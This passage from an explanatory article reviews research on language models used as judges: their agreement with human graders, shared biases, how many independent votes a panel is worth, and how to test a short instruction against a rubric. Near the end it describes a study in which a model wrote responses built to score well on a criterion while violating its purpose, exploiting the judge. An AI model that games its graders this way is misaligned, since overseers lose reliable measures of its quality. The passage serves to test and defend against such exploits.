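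The other datasets showed no clear effect. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.027 on dialogue, less than the 0.05 Han and Kim had required in advance, and fell by 0.012 on the medical conversations. The judges' agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine planned tests. The medical test was also weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

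On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after Opus clarified the disputed clauses than after it clarified the others. None of these differences is significant. A possible explanation is that Opus had access to the judges' disagreements but not to the human graders' reading of the clauses, so it may have settled some disputes in favor of the wrong reading.

The experts rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which strong judges already know well. Agreement with the experts stayed between 0.480 and 0.516 under all six versions. This suggests that careful wording adds little when the standard is familiar, though the interval allows for a small gain or loss. Every version included a rubric, so the experiment can't show that a rubric is unnecessary.

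### Judges can share a different standard

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely judges' shared opinions match people's. Five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people also rated every answer. The first three columns of figures show the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

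| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Shared opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but much less well with people. Random error alone can't explain this, since it would lower all three correlations. The last column estimates the correlation between the judges' shared opinion and the people's, using a standard correction for random error:

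$$r_{\text{shared}} = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{HH}}}$$

Here $r_{JH}$ is the correlation between a judge and a person, $r_{JJ}$ between two judges, and $r_{HH}$ between two people. If judges and people held the same opinion and differed only through random error, the result would be 1. It is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, so the judges seem to have rated something related to, but different from, what people rated.

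The match was much closer for task quality, which covers whether an answer meets requirements a grader can check. This is the only checkable quality in the study, so the contrast needs testing on other checkable qualities. The gap between judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

### What the judges may have in common

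Judges may agree because they all reward polish. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives the example of an investor pitch for a company that would sell tutoring to schoolchildren in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, praising its format and confident growth figures. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave a 3.7. Gemini still gave 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning the ban into an advantage.

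Song and colleagues also varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. The correlation between Gemini's and GPT-5.1's scores averaged 0.24 when each wrote its own rubric. It rose to 0.63 when they shared only the names of five criteria, such as content and style, and stayed at 0.63 when they shared a full rubric.

Song and colleagues interpret the low agreement between judges using separate rubrics as evidence that judges normally agree on surface features. But judges with different rubrics are grading different things, which would lower their agreement even if they understood every text perfectly. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which scores were better.

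Judges can rank models almost perfectly even when agreement on individual outputs is much weaker, as Thakur and colleagues found with trivia answers. In Song and colleagues' study, the judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.72. As in Thakur and colleagues' study, the models differed widely in ability. The near-identical rankings in *Magis-Bench* may likewise be a poor guide to how well its judges agree on a single answer.

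Judges also make the same mistakes when they grade with written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three small LLM judges from different companies with Jev, a model that gives only probabilities for the permitted answers. On all seven datasets with ordered levels, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human grades. On one set of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and people.

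The researchers then took the 84 wrong verdicts on which Jev was most confident, 12 from each dataset. The LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Larger models from the same companies repeated it almost as often.

The judges may not have been wrong in all of these cases, because the human graders had each dataset's original instructions while the judges read new versions of the criteria. As with PersonaChat, the judges may have missed a convention that only the graders knew. Missing a convention can't explain the results of *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), in which judges predicted the outcomes of A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of something to different users. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than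 with the real outcomes. Chance affects close tests, which limits how well any judge could predict them, but it wouldn't make the judges agree on the wrong version.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The prompt was short and defined none of these labels. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ, a panel of k judges is worth

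$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would reach about 94% accuracy as a panel. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

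Many of the judges' errors were debatable, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But a dataset with definite answers gave nearly the same result, at 1.99 votes. A developer would need human labels to find out which judge on the panel is best, so using the whole panel may still be sensible when there are no labels.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority on the other items. Agreement was therefore informative, but much less so than it appeared, since a unanimous verdict from independent judges would almost never be wrong.

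Changing the instruction did not make the judges more independent. The panel was worth 2.17 votes with a reworded prompt and 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step. Adding more models didn't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes by the same measure. It also found that in panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, replacing one or two with weaker judges that made different errors raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

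### When a panel does better than one judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for panels. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

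| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. Its ranking of models also correlated better with that of Chatbot Arena users, at 0.917 compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. But on the factual questions, the panel was hardly better than its best member. Much of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

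Al Zubaer and colleagues found larger gains on German law exams, where combining open models raised weighted kappa by up to 0.15 over the best single model. The gains were largest when the judges had both the rubric and a sample solution. *GPBam* (2026), a newer German law test, cites this result as a reason for using the median score of three judges from different developers.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each individual judge. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Kohli found a much smaller difference. The three most similar pairs of judges in that panel came from different companies, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee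 independent errors.

Using several judges helps counter their preference for their own model family, which *Who Judges Matters* put at 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points for four families. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Even in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, larger panels gave scores closer to those of human raters. The study reports angles between sets of scores, which the table converts to approximate correlations with the average of two human raters.

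| Quality rated | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Two judges were enough to match a person on task quality, but even five fell short on the other qualities. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no panel of such judges, however large, would match one person on those. This may be too pessimistic, because the formula for averaging several wordings also fits the figures for hallucinations, and it predicts that eight equally varied judges would match one person. However, averaging can't remove the errors that judges share, just as it can't remove those that wordings share, so the formula's prediction never exceeds 0.49, however many judges are added. A judge that perfectly captured the people's shared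 opinion would reach about 0.73.

A modest number of human grades can reveal whether judges that agree with one another all differ from humans in the same way. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared scores from a panel of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models with 300 scores from medical experts. The judges agreed closely with one another and generally well with the experts, but they were consistently stricter. The researchers therefore used the expert scores to adjust the panel's.

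## How can one test whether a short instruction is enough?

One can have the judge grade the same outputs with the short instruction and with the rubric, then compare both sets of verdicts with human grades to see whether the rubric improves accuracy enough to matter. A few hundred human grades are often enough to determine this and, separately, whether the better prompt is accurate enough to use. Some useful checks need no human grades.

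### Setting up the comparison

The test outputs should be similar to those the judge will grade in practice, both in how good they are and in how much their quality varies. Almost any instruction looks good on a test set that mixes a leading model's answers with a weak model's.

At least two people should grade the same outputs without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. Their agreement shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. If they grade with the rubric, the rubric prompt has an advantage, because it gives the judge the same guidance they used. This advantage is fair for an exam, where the rubric is the official standard. If the aim is to predict which responses users like, people should grade without the rubric.

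The short instruction should name the quality that people graded. If the rubric contains the right answer, the short instruction should too, or the test will measure the value of having the answer instead of the value of the criteria. It also helps to set aside about 50 graded outputs for adjusting the prompts and score cut-offs. If a developer tries ten wordings and reports the best one's score on the same outputs, that score will be too high.

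### What to check before paying for human grades

The easiest check is to compare the pass/fail verdicts that the short instruction and the detailed rubric produce on the same outputs. If the verdicts differ on only 2% of outputs, the two prompts' accuracy can't differ by more than 2 percentage points, whatever the correct verdicts are. A developer who can accept a loss of 2 points can therefore drop the rubric without collecting any grades. Running each prompt several times and with different wordings shows how much of the difference is noise.

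*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer series of such checks on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored the feedback of two small models on seven qualities, including correctness and safety. Simple counts showed that one judge gave 8% of its scores outside the permitted levels. They also showed that GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of six test conditions, so those scores couldn't separate good responses from bad ones.

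One can also test a short instruction on outputs with known defects. In 35 responses, the model kept writing until the length limit, nearly always adding repeated, irrelevant or invented text after the feedback. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave these an average of 0.27 out of 1 for following instructions, compared with 0.96 for other responses from the same models. Granite-4.2-30B, an open model, rated their relevance at 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the others, so it apparently ignored the irrelevant text. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher than the others for completeness. DeShong and colleagues count that as a failure, but the feedback may have been complete before the stray text began.

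None of these checks can show which judge is right. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39% of one model's responses, and Granite did so in 4.5%. Across both models, GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 such flags that no other judge shared. It may have caught errors that the others missed or flagged sound advice. DeShong and colleagues propose that dental experts settle this by grading responses without seeing the judges' scores, but no expert has done so yet.

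### Ranking systems or grading one person's work

In the dental study, the judges' average correctness scores for the same model ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but each judge's averages for the two models were within 0.04 of each other. The choice of judge would matter a great deal with a fixed pass mark, but it hardly mattered for comparing the two models, since no judge found a clear difference in correctness.

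A judge can be less accurate on each output when it is used to rank systems than when it is used to grade individual outputs, because random errors average out. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones. If 70% of system A's outputs are good, the judge passes 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. If 60% of system B's are good, it passes 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but with 1,000 outputs from each system, the judge will rank A first more than 99% of the time. But if the same judge grades a student's essay, the verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, no matter how many other essays the judge grades.

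But a judge that favors long answers will rank the wordier system too high no matter how many outputs it grades. Systems of similar quality are also hard to rank. If A and B were only 1 point apart, the gap in the judge's grades would be 0.6 points, and detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 outputs from each system.

The intended use therefore determines what to compare with the human grades.

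| Use of the judge | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Each system's average score, and the resulting order |
| Choosing the better of two outputs | Share of pairs with the same winner, with each pair shown in both orders |
| Passing or failing single outputs | Share of good outputs passed and share of bad ones caught |
| Grading single outputs on a scale | Weighted kappa, and the average signed error |

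### How many outputs to test

The number depends on how often exactly one of the two prompts is right. Suppose this happens on 15% of outputs. The rubric alone is right on 10% and the short instruction alone on 5%, so the rubric is 5 points more accurate. With D for the 15% and d for the 5-point difference, the required number of outputs is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2} = \frac{(0.759 + 0.323)^2}{0.0025} \approx 470$$

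The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of this size. Using the same outputs for both prompts saves a lot of work. If the two prompts were tested on different outputs and the accuracies were 80% and 85%, the test would need about 900 outputs per prompt.

To compare the prompts, people only need to grade the 70 or so outputs, out of 470, that got different verdicts. When both prompts give the same pass/fail verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so that output doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. The outputs with different verdicts are probably the hardest to grade, so it is worth having two people grade each. To measure either prompt's overall accuracy, people must also grade a random sample of the rest.

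Mistakes in the human grades make the difference look smaller. If 10% of the grades are wrong at random, a true difference of 5 points looks like 4, and the test needs about 730 outputs.

A small test can miss a real difference between the short instruction and the rubric, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the short instruction is enough. The confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is more informative. If the two prompts are equally accurate and only one of them is right on 15% of outputs, the 95% interval is about ±3.5 percentage points with 470 outputs and ±7.6 with 100, so a test on 100 outputs can rule out only a large loss of accuracy. A developer should decide beforehand how much accuracy the rubric must add to be worth using.

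### Does the rubric add anything to the judge's own verdict?

A rubric can look effective if researchers compare it only with other rubrics, so a test also needs a judge with no rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) has a model derive general rubrics from human choices between responses and then audits those rubrics. One part of the audit, called preference fit, measures whether a judge predicts human choices better with the rubric than without it. The table shows how often three judges picked the preferred response when they gave a single verdict. Each figure is an average over four datasets with 3,000 test pairs each.

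| Judge | No rubric | First rubric | Repaired rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

The first rubric made every judge less accurate. The repaired rubric kept only the criteria on which the preferred responses usually scored higher, and accuracy returned to about its level with no rubric. Roy and colleagues report an improvement from 65.0% to 68.6% across judges and prompt formats, but they measure it from their own first rubric. Compared with no rubric, the repaired one changed accuracy by between -0.6 and +0.8 points in the table. These changes are smaller than the margin of error for a single accuracy figure, which was 1.3 to 1.9 points depending on the dataset. The rubrics had to cover many kinds of request, so the result is weak evidence about a rubric written for one exam question.

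A short instruction and a detailed rubric can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so the rubric may still add information. To check, a developer can average the two scores and see whether the average agrees with human ratings better than the short instruction's score does. If it does, that suggests the rubric adds information, but averaging two runs of the short instruction might help as much, so the developer should test that too.

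A judge used for training needs a further test, because the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. With the first rubric, 46.4% of these responses scored at least 7 out of 10 and were confirmed as exploits by another model. With the revised wording, the figure was 36.0%. They didn't run this test with a short instruction.

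### Can the judge replace a human grader?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people grade the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each output, measure how closely the judge's grade matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the omitted person's grade does. For categories, this is the share of exact matches. For scores, it is the root mean square distance.
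2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human grades cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
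5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer to the group on 12 of 100 outputs, the omitted person is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 82% and the person 88%. With the allowance for experts, the judge has to score significantly above 68%, which it does easily. With the allowance for crowd workers, the threshold is 78%, and 82% isn't significantly higher. When the researchers varied the allowance for four models from 2024, all four passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset with one below 0.05. A passing result therefore means little unless the study states and justifies its allowance.

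Passing means the judge represents the group about as well as another grader of the same kind would, after the allowance for cost. An inaccurate judge can still pass, because careless graders are easy to match. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the human graders agreed with each other. They also advise against using only two graders, since leaving one out means comparing the judge with a single person's opinion.

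A judge can also pass by giving nearly everything the most common grade. On SummEval, people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency. Mistral 7B passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across all the criteria correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores. Giving rare grades more weight reduces this problem. If only the order of the outputs matters, researchers can run the test on ranks instead of scores.

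In many datasets, different people grade different outputs, so researchers can't leave out one person at a time. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) solve this by repeatedly drawing three human grades for each output and replacing one with the judge's. The judge passes if the test shows that this raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human graders have an alpha of 0.60, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

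This test also often needed only about 100 outputs. Omar and colleagues checked it on an image dataset with known correct labels as well. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in simulations even random answers could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

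Across 20 datasets, 18 judges passed the test in 37% of cases with a plain prompt and in 35% when they reasoned step by step. The task mattered much more, since every judge passed the test on restaurant reviews and none did on a dataset about persuasion.

Neither test compares two prompts directly, so a short instruction could narrowly fail and a rubric narrowly pass even if their verdicts were almost equally good. It makes more sense to compare the prompts on the same outputs first, and then test whether the chosen one can replace a person.

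### Planting omissions

Judges often overlook what an output leaves out. A random sample may not reveal this, because it may contain too few serious omissions and the people grading it may miss them too. A separate test set solves both problems. Someone who knows the task copies complete outputs and deletes one required point from each copy. The judge then grades the originals and the copies with each prompt. The test measures how many damaged copies the judge catches with each prompt and how many complete originals it wrongly fails.

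Someone other than the rubric's author should choose what to delete from the outputs, because the author would tend to delete points that the rubric already covers. Some copies should lose only an optional detail, to check that the judge doesn't penalize outputs just for being shorter. The edited copies should stay out of the main sample, because they would make omissions look more common than they are and distort the accuracy figures.

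Testing the judge on 50 damaged copies gives a rough estimate of its catch rate. If it catches 40, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches all 50, it could still be missing about 6% of such omissions.

If the rubric catches omissions that the short instruction misses, adding a list of the required points to the short instruction may be enough, without the rest of the rubric. The developer can test this on the same test set.
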